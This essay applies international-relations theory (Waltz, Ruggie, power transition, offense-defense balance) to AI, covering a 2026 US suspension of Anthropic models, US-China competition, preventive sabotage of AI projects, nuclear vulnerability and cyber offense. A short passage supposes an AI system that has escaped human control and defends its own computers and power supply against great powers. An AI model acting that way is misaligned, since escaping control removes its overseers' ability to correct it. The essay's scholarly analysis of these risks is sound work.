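On June 12, 2026, the US government showed its power over an AI company by ordering Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer.

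Anthropic complied even though it thought the order was wrong. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood the concern to be a narrow method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any bypass. It objected to recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

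This is how Waltz would expect a great power to treat a company, and the government's motive hardly affects that point. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in Transformer, suggests that the administration was less frightened by the model than angry about a long dispute over military uses of Anthropic's technology. If so, the government was able to punish a leading AI company for resisting it. Foreign governments had no say in whether their citizens kept access, so the episode also showed one state's power over others, exercised through a company.

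OpenAI faced pressure in the same month. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of US companies at the government's request, and called the government's supposedly voluntary testing program a licensing regime in practice. Later that year, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion.

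There is also evidence that the companies influence the rules. An earlier version of the June executive order on AI asked for up to 90 days of early government access to new models. The signed version asked for 30, which Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described as a victory for the industry. In the White House Accord of September 29, leading companies agreed to voluntary safety standards. Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

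But a group can influence a government while remaining subject to it. Farmers and arms manufacturers have shaped laws for generations without becoming independent powers. The administration accepted voluntary standards in September, but it had forced a company to withdraw two products in June, so the companies had good reason to think it could use compulsion again.

Bradford's point about dependence is a better argument for the companies' power. In May 2026, the US military announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A government can suspend a commercial model for a few weeks with moderate harm to itself. Suspending a model that ran the government's intelligence analysis or air defenses would be much harder. If a company could refuse an order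 because the state could not manage without it, and could protect itself against retaliation, Waltz's reply would begin to fail. The June order shows only that neither Anthropic nor its models were in that position in 2026.

The same test applies to an AI system that escaped human control. It would become a new kind of unit if it could defend its own computers and power supply against the great powers. If a company instead used AI to take over a government from within, the change would matter greatly to people in that country, but it would not count as structural under Waltz's definition, which ignores who rules a state.

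### Ruggie and the end of the Middle Ages

Ruggie argued that Waltz's standard for a change of system, which the argument so far has used, would miss the most important change in international politics in the past thousand years, the shift from medieval to modern Europe. Waltz himself described medieval Europe as anarchic, like the modern system, and the difference between the two can't be reduced to how power was distributed.

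According to Ruggie, the change was in how political units were separated from one another. Modern states claim exclusive control of their own territory, whereas medieval rulers had overlapping and incomplete rights, and one person could owe allegiance to several lords. Ruggie borrowed an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, who imagined a king of France sending three letters on the same day. One goes to the count of Flanders, his vassal. Another goes to the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire who also receives an annual pension from the French king in return for allegiance. The last goes to the king of Sicily, a sovereign ruler who also belongs to the French royal family. These letters would be difficult to sort into domestic and foreign policy.

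Ruggie thought Waltz had missed this because he misread "differentiation" to mean that units do different jobs, which is why Waltz left it out of international structure. Ruggie took it to mean the principle that separates the units. He compared modern sovereignty to private property, which gives an owner the right to exclude everyone else.

Waltz has a partial answer. Medieval lords had no common ruler to protect them and relied on their own warriors, as Ruggie acknowledges in his notes, so anarchy had some of its expected effects. But Waltz's definition does not capture how overlapping allegiances affected whom a lord had to fight and who had a claim on his land.

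Ruggie's version clarifies Bremmer's claim about the end of the Westphalian system. AI would cause a change on this scale if it broke the link between authority and exclusive territory. For example, a company's AI systems might settle a person's disputes, guard their property and decide what they were allowed to do, under rules that no government could override, while the person still owed taxes and military service to a state. That person would answer to two authorities, somewhat as the count of Luxembourg did.

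Current AI companies are far from this. They set rules for users in many countries, but governments can still exclude them. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. Ruggie also warned against treating every intrusion as the end of sovereignty. He observed that governments constantly interfere with private property, yet nobody concludes that property has become irrelevant.

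He also proposed a cause of change that Waltz had left out. This was "dynamic density", the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for the quantity, speed and variety of transactions in a society. In one economic history that Ruggie summarized, population growth, wider markets and the advantages of organizing protection on a larger scale helped push medieval Europe toward new property rights and larger states. AI agents that trade, negotiate and write contracts for millions of people could increase the quantity, speed and variety of transactions. But Ruggie pointed out that Europe's rulers had largely imposed the new arrangements from above, and that no one holds a comparable position in the international system. He also tentatively concluded that rising density in his own time had led states to adapt their rights without abandoning the principle behind them.

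This means AI could cause the kind of transformation Ruggie described, but it gives little reason to expect one soon. Waltz's theory predicts no such transformation, which gives his followers only weak evidence that AI will not cause one. Ruggie's most damaging criticism was that continuity in the theory is partly "a product of premise", because the theory explains how anarchy reproduces itself but contains nothing that could end it.

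## AI and the distribution of power among states

AI could change the distribution of capabilities more easily than any other part of Waltz's definition of structure. In his 1979 book, Waltz ranked states by their combined strength in population, territory, resources, economic output, military force, and political stability and competence. AI could add to a state's economic output and military force, perhaps by enough to change which states are great powers.

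### Two powers, one or many

One forecast is that AI will entrench the United States and China as the two leading powers, because few other countries can pay for the chips, electricity and engineers that the largest models need. Research ties between countries are partly consistent with this forecast. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), a study of whether AI science is splitting into rival camps, finds that Britain and Germany integrate with the United States but not with China. It also finds that China's influence over international research is growing, though its main partners cover less of the world.

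Whether such ties affect polarity depends on how polarity is defined. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (2019) argues that a count of poles should take alliances into account, because the same distribution of power can have one pole or two depending on who is connected to whom. Waltz leaves alliances out, so by his count German scientists could work with Americans for decades without changing the number of great powers.

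A second forecast is that AI will restore American primacy. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, supports it with a line from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a small American lead might compound into a much larger one, but they doubt that it would let the United States dominate everyone else. Another reason for doubt is Waltz's (2000) view that a system with one great power is the least durable kind, because the leader takes on too many tasks abroad and other states come to fear it.

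Other writers expect AI to spread power. An article in Lawfare argues that weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that digital technology is even easier to copy, so a temporary lead brings little reward. The article may be right that the technology will spread, but that would not necessarily change polarity. If Brazil and the United States both acquire cheap and capable AI, Brazil becomes stronger but not necessarily a great power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon expects AI to give individuals and small groups easier access to biological and chemical weapons. That could kill a great many people without changing the ranking of states.

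The forecast of two powers is the safest of these for the near future, mainly because the United States and China already lead on most of Waltz's other measures of power. But forecasts of polarity have a poor record. In 1993, for example, Waltz expected Germany and Japan to become great powers again.

### Whether two powers are safer than many

Waltz preferred two great powers to several partly because he thought miscalculation was more dangerous than overreaction. He also thought two powers balance each other more reliably. Each can answer a threat by building up its own forces, whereas a state in a multipolar system often depends on allies who may hesitate or change sides. Because each superpower treats a gain by the other as its own loss, neither can ignore a distant problem while it grows. Waltz even regarded the frequent crises of the Cold War as a good sign, since they showed that the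 two sides were confronting each other early, over small matters.

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that a system with many powers is more stable than one with two. Two rivals can concentrate on each other, but when there are many powers, each has to divide its attention among several possible enemies, and an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next.

The historical evidence cannot settle the dispute. The Cold War is the only modern case of bipolarity, and it coincided with nuclear weapons, which may explain the peace between the superpowers. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland found that the ancient bipolar rivalries between Athens and Sparta and between Rome and Carthage both ended in major war. He argued that a declining state is more willing to attack in a bipolar system because it has only one strong rival to defeat, whereas in a multipolar system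 it would have to worry about other strong states even after a victory.

AI also weakens Waltz's argument that two powers can keep close track of each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Washington and Beijing could therefore watch each other constantly and still disagree about which of them was ahead.

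### Invention and diffusion

Forecasts about polarity also depend on how technology makes a state powerful. Many historians and strategists think a country rises by dominating a few new industries before anyone else and collecting the profits. A 2024 IMF review of Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* credits Paul Kennedy and other influential historians with popularizing this account. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, describes such a country as having a near-monopoly on innovation in those industries.

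Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees, arguing that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to do so. The country that gains most is the one that adopts them most widely, even if others invented them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, then a new industry. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and standardized parts through American manufacturing. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy. Ding explains such differences largely by education, because adoption requires many ordinary engineers as well as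 a few brilliant ones.

If Ding is right, building a very capable AI model first would matter less than getting hospitals, factories and government offices to use it well. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) accordingly recommends that the United States prepare for a long effort to spread the use of AI rather than a short race to a single breakthrough. Fearon similarly argues that even if an AI system designed an excellent drone swarm, an army would still have to build factories, train people and make thousands of small decisions before it could use one.

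The best objection is that AI, unlike electricity, may help people adopt it. An AI agent can write software, train staff and do some of the work of the missing engineers, whereas a generator could not teach factory owners how to redesign their factories. A country that led in invention might then also lead in diffusion. Military uses may also be an exception, because a few experts with a superior model could break into foreign networks without any change in the wider economy.

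### The gap between the United States and China

The United States narrowly leads China in AI models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the gap between the two countries shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

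The gap in chips is much wider. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their data in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the shares are rough. The gap is partly due to US restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China, which began in 2022.

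Adoption is harder to compare. China's official internet information center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 36.5 percent of the population. The Pew Research Center found that 34 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025. Neither figure measures how much the users' work improved. China has a clear lead in industrial robots, a related technology. It installed 295,000 in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a similar difference in AI strategy. China is putting AI into many parts of its physical economy, while American companies concentrate on office work and more general AI.

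Ding (2023), however, told a US Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China was far from being a science and technology superpower if judged by its capacity for diffusion. The robot figures do not contradict this, because his theory concerns adoption across the whole economy and robots are concentrated in manufacturing. The figures on chips and adoption predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the current size of the gap, but they do show that the country with more computing power does not lead on every measure of use.

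### Rising and declining powers

Some theorists think the number of great powers matters less than whether one is overtaking another. A. F. K. Organski set out what became known as power-transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). Countries industrialize at different times and speeds, so a large latecomer will sometimes catch up with the leading state. Organski thought the danger of war was greatest as the latecomer approached equality, if it was dissatisfied with the international order the leader had built. Many theorists had thought instead that equal power keeps the peace because neither side can count on winning.

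Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), paid more attention to the leading state. As its share of the world's wealth falls, the international order becomes more expensive for it to maintain. It can look for new resources, reduce its commitments or attack the challenger while it still has the advantage. Such shifts sometimes lead to war, as when Germany's rise helped bring about the First World War, but Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully.

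Neither theory fully explains why the two states would not make a deal. War destroys lives and property, so some division of whatever is in dispute would leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon suggested two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on one. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, especially since each has a motive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which they know everything relevant but still can't trust each other to keep the agreement. Robert Powell developed the second explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when neither side is mistaken about anything.

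### A worked case of the commitment problem

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability q₁ and a war in the second with a lower probability, q₂. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the prize in both. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by c.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 2q₁ − c. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period, the rival has no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting then, which is q₂ − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + q₂ − c. The cost of war appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the declining state attacks if:

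2q₁ > 1 + q₂

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is 0.7 now (q₁) and will later be q₂. It attacks now if q₂ is below 0.4, which means its chance of winning will fall by more than 0.3, its present chance of losing. For example, it attacks if q₂ is 0.2, because 2q₁ (1.4) is more than 1 + q₂ (1.2). It waits if q₂ is 0.5, because 1 + q₂ is then 1.5.

The attack is wasteful for both sides. If q₂ is 0.2 and c is 0.1, war now gives the declining state 1.3 and the rising state 0.5. Suppose the rising state offered the whole prize now and 0.4 of it later. The declining state would get 1.4 and the rising state 0.6, so both would gain. But in the second period the declining state could get only 0.1 by fighting, so the rising state would be tempted to give it only that instead of the promised 0.4. The declining state foresees this and attacks, because no authority above them could enforce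 the promise.

The costs cancel only if the declining state would still be willing to fight in the second period. If c is greater than q₂, it would gain nothing by fighting then, so its rival would not have to offer it anything. Waiting would be worth at most 1, so with q₁ at 0.7, the state would attack now only if c were below 0.4. If a nuclear war cost each side several times the value of the prize, c would be far above 0.4 and the state would not attack.

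### Preventive attack over AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. It starts from an international system with no central authority, in which a rising state alarms its rivals. If one state were about to gain sole control of superintelligence, the paper argues, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project first. Their methods could range from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing data centers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) and hope it would deter every state from seeking sole control.

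With q₁ at 0.7 and q₂ at 0.5, the declining state in the worked case would not start a war. But it might risk sabotage to stop q₂ from falling, if it thought the other side would not retaliate heavily. Sabotage would bring smaller losses than war, and if it kept the state's chance of winning at 0.7, it would improve the state's position in the second period by 0.2.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that MAIM would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, because superintelligence would probably develop through many small steps and arrive in some fields before others. Two states that constantly threatened each other over such an unclear limit might start a war by mistake. AI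 Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly objects that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress more reliably than they probably can.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival, and that the right measures could make this tendency stabilizing. Their reply is a reasonable prediction of what frightened governments might try, but it does not resolve the difficulty Mazarr raised, because governments would still need to agree roughly on which projects were dangerous.

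Fearon questions the size of the shift. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI is unlikely to let a state destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop every bomb the rival might send. An attacker could never test such a complicated operation in advance, and the defender could use decoys, hide more weapons or smuggle them into the attacker's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, even a large American lead in AI would not threaten China's survival as a state, and q₂ would not fall far in a war over China's survival. It might fall further in a dispute over territory that mattered less to both sides.

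Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider war unlikely. They analyze three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The worked case suggests a possible reason. In that case, a state whose present chance of winning is 0.5 or less never attacks, however bad its future looks, because 2q₁ cannot exceed 1. A state with a monopoly on AGI would probably have a better chance than that, and would expect to lose this advantage as others caught up.

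Rendall and colleagues accept many of these doubts but are less reassured by them. They note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The risk would be greatest if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

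Patell and Guest look for ways to make the stronger state's promises believable. In the worked case with c at 0.1, the rising state could prevent an attack by guaranteeing its rival at least 0.3 of the prize in the second period. But they think ordinary guarantees might fail. A president who broke a public promise would lose some reputation, but that loss may seem small compared with permanent dominance. A government's intentions may also worsen once it has the power to act on them. Patell and Guest therefore consider ways to make domination difficult or impossible as well as ways to penalize it, though some depend on technology that does not exist.

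### Real shifts and feared ones

Whether the declining state attacks in the worked case depends on q₂, which is a forecast. Suppose the state thinks its rival's AI project will either succeed and reduce the state's own chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2, or fail and leave it at 0.7. The expected value of q₂ drops below 0.4 only if success is more than 60 percent likely. Facing the same project, a state that put the probability of success at 50 percent would wait, and one that put it at 70 percent would attack.

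Waltz would place the difference between these two states at the unit level rather than the structural level, because what leaders believe about the future distribution of capabilities is a fact about the leaders. If Chinese leaders bombed American data centers because they wrongly expected a breakthrough, no shift in capabilities would have caused the attack. Anarchy would be part of the explanation, because nobody could guarantee China's safety if the breakthrough came. But it could not explain why China attacked that year, since anarchy had existed all along.

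Even an actual shift in power might leave structure, as Waltz defines it, unchanged. If AI helped China overtake the United States, there would still be two great powers, so he would still count the system as bipolar. Organski would consider the same event a major danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective can also include the mere fear of such a shift, since one of their questions was whether a technology makes competition look winner-take-all.

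In a collection by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than what the technology can actually do. He also notes that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. Mazarr likewise reports that Chinese experts do not currently expect a sudden strategic defeat. In the same collection, Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might reduce the danger by shortening the period in which each side has to guess at the other's progress. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security.

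In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark draws an uncomfortable implication from RAND's research on preventive attack. Policymakers need to understand how powerful AI may become, but the more they believe it could transform the balance of power, the more reason they may see to attack a rival's project.

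## Offense and defense: a finer-grained account of structure

Structure in Waltz's sense rarely changes, but the danger of war can rise and fall within a few years. Other realists agree with Waltz that states under anarchy have to protect themselves, but they explain part of these changes by how easy it is to attack. Ease of attack depends partly on technology, so their theories can cover the threats to nuclear deterrence and computer networks that Waltz's definition leaves out.

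### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem scholars call the security dilemma. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that people inside a country can often avoid this problem. Putting bars on the windows, for example, alarms only criminals. But Britain needed a large navy before 1914 to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended.

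Jervis published his article a year before Waltz's book appeared. If anarchy is so dangerous, he asked, "why are we not all dead?" He answered that the security dilemma is severe in some conditions and mild in others. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait and see what its rivals do. If every state were a self-sufficient island, a small army and some coastal defenses would protect it, and anarchy would matter much less.

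Jervis thought two variables were crucial. The first is whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. The second is whether a state that only wants to defend itself looks different from one preparing to attack. A state that relies on fortresses can't do much harm abroad, but tanks can lead an invasion or stop one, so having them reveals little about a state's aims. Jervis combined the variables into four possible worlds and gave a nuclear version of each.

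| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers and defenders look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on missiles that a first strike could destroy. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Both sides rely on land-based missiles that are hard to destroy. |
| **Attackers and defenders look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Both sides rely on submarines that the other can find. | Doubly stable. Both sides rely on submarines that the other cannot find. |

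He thought most periods of history came closest to the upper right, because attacking is usually harder than defending but few armies are purely defensive.

### Measuring the advantage

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance more exactly in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998), as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender's forces cost $10 billion and an attacker needs $30 billion to break through, the ratio is 3. If a new technology lets the attacker succeed with $15 billion, the ratio falls to 1.5, which is a shift toward offense even though defense is still cheaper.

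This ratio measures how big a spending lead an attacker needs. It is separate from power, or how much each state can spend, which is what Waltz's distribution of capabilities describes. At a ratio of 3, defense has the advantage, but a state that spends four times as much as its neighbor can still conquer it.

The ratio also affects arms races. Suppose each side could use its new weapons for either attack or defense. At a ratio of 2, a state can offset $100 million of new enemy forces with $50 million of its own. Its rival can answer with $25 million, and the increases soon become negligible. At a ratio of 0.5, the state needs $200 million to offset the first $100 million. Its rival then needs $400 million, and the race accelerates until one side runs out of money. Jervis made the same argument without numbers.

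He treated the reward for striking first as a separate question. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera (1998) gave the example of a surprise attack that would turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, neither side can conquer the other before or after the attack. If it requires only 1.5 to one, the weaker state can win by striking first and may be conquered if it waits, so even a government that wanted peace would be tempted to attack.

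Van Evera also expected easy conquest to make agreements harder to reach. When conquest is easy, states hide more of their activities because a lost secret could be fatal, and they demand stricter inspections because even a small violation could be fatal. If AI gave attackers a large advantage, governments might therefore have a greater need for a treaty on military AI but find it harder to verify.

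### Fine-grained structure and structural modifiers

In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera argued that realists had paid too much attention to the "gross structure" of power, meaning how much power each state has in total. He was more interested in its "fine-grained structure", or how particular kinds of power are spread among states. These include the power to attack as opposed to defend, and the power to strike first as opposed to retaliate. If two equally strong states have a thousand missiles each, the gross structure is the same whether the missiles are hidden or exposed, but the states have a strong reason to fire first only if the missiles are exposed.

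Van Evera considered Waltz's variables too coarse because they explain little about the risk of war and offer few ways to reduce it. No government can easily turn a multipolar world into a bipolar one, but governments can build better defenses or form defensive alliances.

Glenn Snyder reached a similar position by a different argument in *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory* (1996). He accepted that a theory may concentrate on a few big causes, but objected that Waltz said little about how structure affects behavior. He proposed a category of "structural modifiers", which includes military technology, norms and institutions. He considered these neither properties of single states nor "process", a word he reserved for political dealings between states. Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Security Seeking under Anarchy* later listed the offense-defense balance among these modifiers.

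Under Van Evera's proposal, AI that helped attackers would change the structure of power itself, whereas under Snyder's it would change how strongly an unchanged structure pushes states toward conflict.

Snyder's version avoids a circularity in Van Evera's. Van Evera thought the balance depends on geography, military doctrine, alliances and the popularity of governments as well as technology. But if offense is strong partly because generals have chosen offensive plans, the balance cannot fully explain why they chose them. Waltz had excluded alliances and other actions of states to avoid this kind of circularity. Van Evera acknowledged the loop and thought it made matters worse, since states that expect attack to succeed buy offensive weapons, which make attack easier still. Either version can accommodate nuclear weapons more easily than Waltz's theory. Adam MacDonald (2018), in *Saving Grace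 or Achilles Heel*, argues that Waltz came to rely on nuclear weapons to explain peace between the great powers while still placing them at the unit level.

### AI and vulnerable nuclear forces

A country deters a nuclear attack by having a second-strike capability, meaning enough of its weapons would survive the attack to retaliate. Jervis thought this had much the same effect as an advantage for defense. Both sides can have it at once, it costs relatively little, and neither gains by striking first. It also reverses the usual meanings of "offense" and "defense", because a state that could shield its cities from missiles could attack without fear of retaliation. Some supporters of limits on missile defense in the 1970s reasoned this way.

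Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried that AI could undermine second-strike capabilities by helping some states collect and process more data. An AI system might combine satellite images, radar and underwater sound to track mobile missiles and submarines that human analysts would lose. The country that owned those weapons would then be less confident that they would survive an attack. In a crisis, it might move them, put them on high alert, let junior officers launch them, or fire them before it lost them. These steps could lead to war even if neither side used AI weapons.

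Finding most of the weapons would not be enough for a safe attack. Suppose a country has 200 launchers, and its enemy has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two would survive, and the chance that none would survive is only about 13 percent. If the country had 20 launchers, that chance would be about 82 percent. Small arsenals are therefore at much greater risk from better sensors. In practice, the chances would not be independent. A cyberattack that disabled the command system might stop every launch at once, and a single mistake in the tracking software might let many launchers escape.

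AI that found submarines would move two nuclear powers from the lower right of Jervis's table to the lower left, a shift he considered unlikely in 1978. He suggested that a peaceful state could reassure its rival by not threatening its submarines, but he also saw that navies hunt submarines to protect merchant ships. AI would make such restraint harder to recognize because software that interprets ocean sensors can serve many purposes, and the world might then look more like the upper left.

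Experts disagree about how far this has gone. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors had already made nuclear forces much easier to destroy than during the Cold War. Edward Geist of RAND answered this kind of argument in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) by pointing out that AI can also help states deceive enemy sensors. James Fearon has also recently raised doubts about a disarming strike, especially because it would be impossible to rehearse. A successful strike on a large and varied arsenal still looks very unlikely, but a government in a crisis may not be confident of that.

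Secrecy would add to the uncertainty. Van Evera found that a first-strike advantage often leads states to conceal their strength and grievances, because revealing them might provoke an attack. It rarely makes both sides fear surprise attack at once, which is the danger people usually associate with it. A navy that had learned to track enemy submarines would also have good reason to hide this, since the enemy could otherwise change its routes, and rivals would have to guess whether the navy could track them.

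### How the balance changes with scale

AI can often do familiar tasks, such as searching for software flaws, on a much larger scale. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied the effect of scale in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They found that greater investment by both sides tends to favor attackers when investment levels are low and defenders when they are high.

In a land war, a small army cannot guard a long border, so a growing enemy force can find gaps and go around it. Once both armies are very large, the defender can cover the whole border. Van Evera made a similar observation about the Western Front in the First World War, where armies grew so large that neither could get around the other.

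The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. The attacker can expect to have 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10 percent of them, 25 at 50 percent, 9 again at 90 percent, and about one at 99 percent.

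This example makes defense look easier than it is. An attacker may need only one flaw, and even when both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of holding at least one that works. The defender must also get its fixes installed. If a fifth of them never reach the target, the attacker has about 21 usable flaws when both sides find 99 percent. Scale eventually helps defenders only if they deploy fixes for the flaws they find.

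### The evidence from cyber operations

By late 2026, AI had clearly made some attacks on computer networks easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found them increasingly able to break into simulated networks. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre believes good security practice stops most attacks.

If the Centre is right, an organization can still protect itself at reasonable cost, and many victims have simply been slow to take the usual precautions. This could change if stronger models can get past those precautions.

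Neither point measures the balance as Glaser and Kaufmann define it. A test of how well a model attacks does not show how much a defender would have to spend to stop the attacks. Defenders can use the same models, with the advantage that they can study and change their own code before anyone attacks. A better test would set AI attackers against AI defenders and compare what each side had to spend.

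The evidence so far fits a temporary lag better than a permanent shift, but a lag can do lasting damage. Hospitals and factories often run equipment for many years after its maker stops fixing the software. If attackers adopt each new model within weeks and these defenders take years, the defenders will always be several models behind, which in practice would be hard to distinguish from an offensive advantage.

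A rise in attacks is also different from the danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described. Criminals who use AI to rob companies are misusing it. The danger Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind was the "cybersecurity dilemma", a term from political scientist Ben Buchanan's 2016 book of that name. A state that wants warning of cyberattacks may break into a rival's networks to look for preparations. If the rival finds the intruder, it can't tell whether the aim was spying or sabotage. AI that made intrusion easier would give even cautious governments more reason to break in early. Evidence about criminal attacks does not show how many governments have done so.

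### Objections to the theory

Critics doubt that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked between the world wars that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis accepted that many cases are unclear. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, seem defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis replied that some cases are still clear. An AI system that finds software flaws is a borderline case, while one that only installs repairs is clearly defensive.

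The balance also depends on skill. Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that it makes little sense to describe a single balance for all of cyberspace, because the cost of attack and defense depends on the capabilities of the organizations involved. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition sets such differences aside by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can. This assumption is useful for comparing technologies but less useful for predicting who will win. AI also complicates the separation of skill from technology, because a model can supply skill that an attacker or defender lacks. Some of the skill that used to distinguish organizations then becomes part of the technology available to all of them.

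In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, first presented in 1995, Fearon called the support for offense-defense theory from European wars "decidedly mixed". He found in its favor that peace among the major powers has coincided with nuclear weapons, and that states that share a border have been much more likely to fight each other than states that do not. But he argued that easy conquest could make leaders more cautious, because a lost war might then destroy their state. Van Evera thought this logic was sound but found very few leaders who had reasoned that way.

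*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to keep the peace. As offense improves, they become worse off, but beyond a certain point further improvement makes them better off again. If the model is right, whether AI that helps attackers leaves states worse off depends on how strong offense already was.

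### Why the theory fits the security examples

This meaning of structure fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's security examples much better than Waltz's does. They ask whether a technology makes aggressive actors harder to identify by creating overlap between defensive and offensive actions, which is almost exactly Jervis's second variable. Their nuclear example concerns the reward for striking first. Unlike anarchy alone, the vulnerability of the weapons can explain why better sensors would make a crisis more dangerous.

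The examples also pass the one-agent test. If a country's missiles are exposed, replacing its president with a calmer one would leave them exposed, and the new president would face the same choice in a crisis. The remedy is to change the conditions of that choice. A government could build quieter submarines or agree with its rivals not to attack one another's nuclear command systems. AI companies could let defenders use a new model before releasing it to everyone else. None of these measures requires a world government or a different number of great powers.

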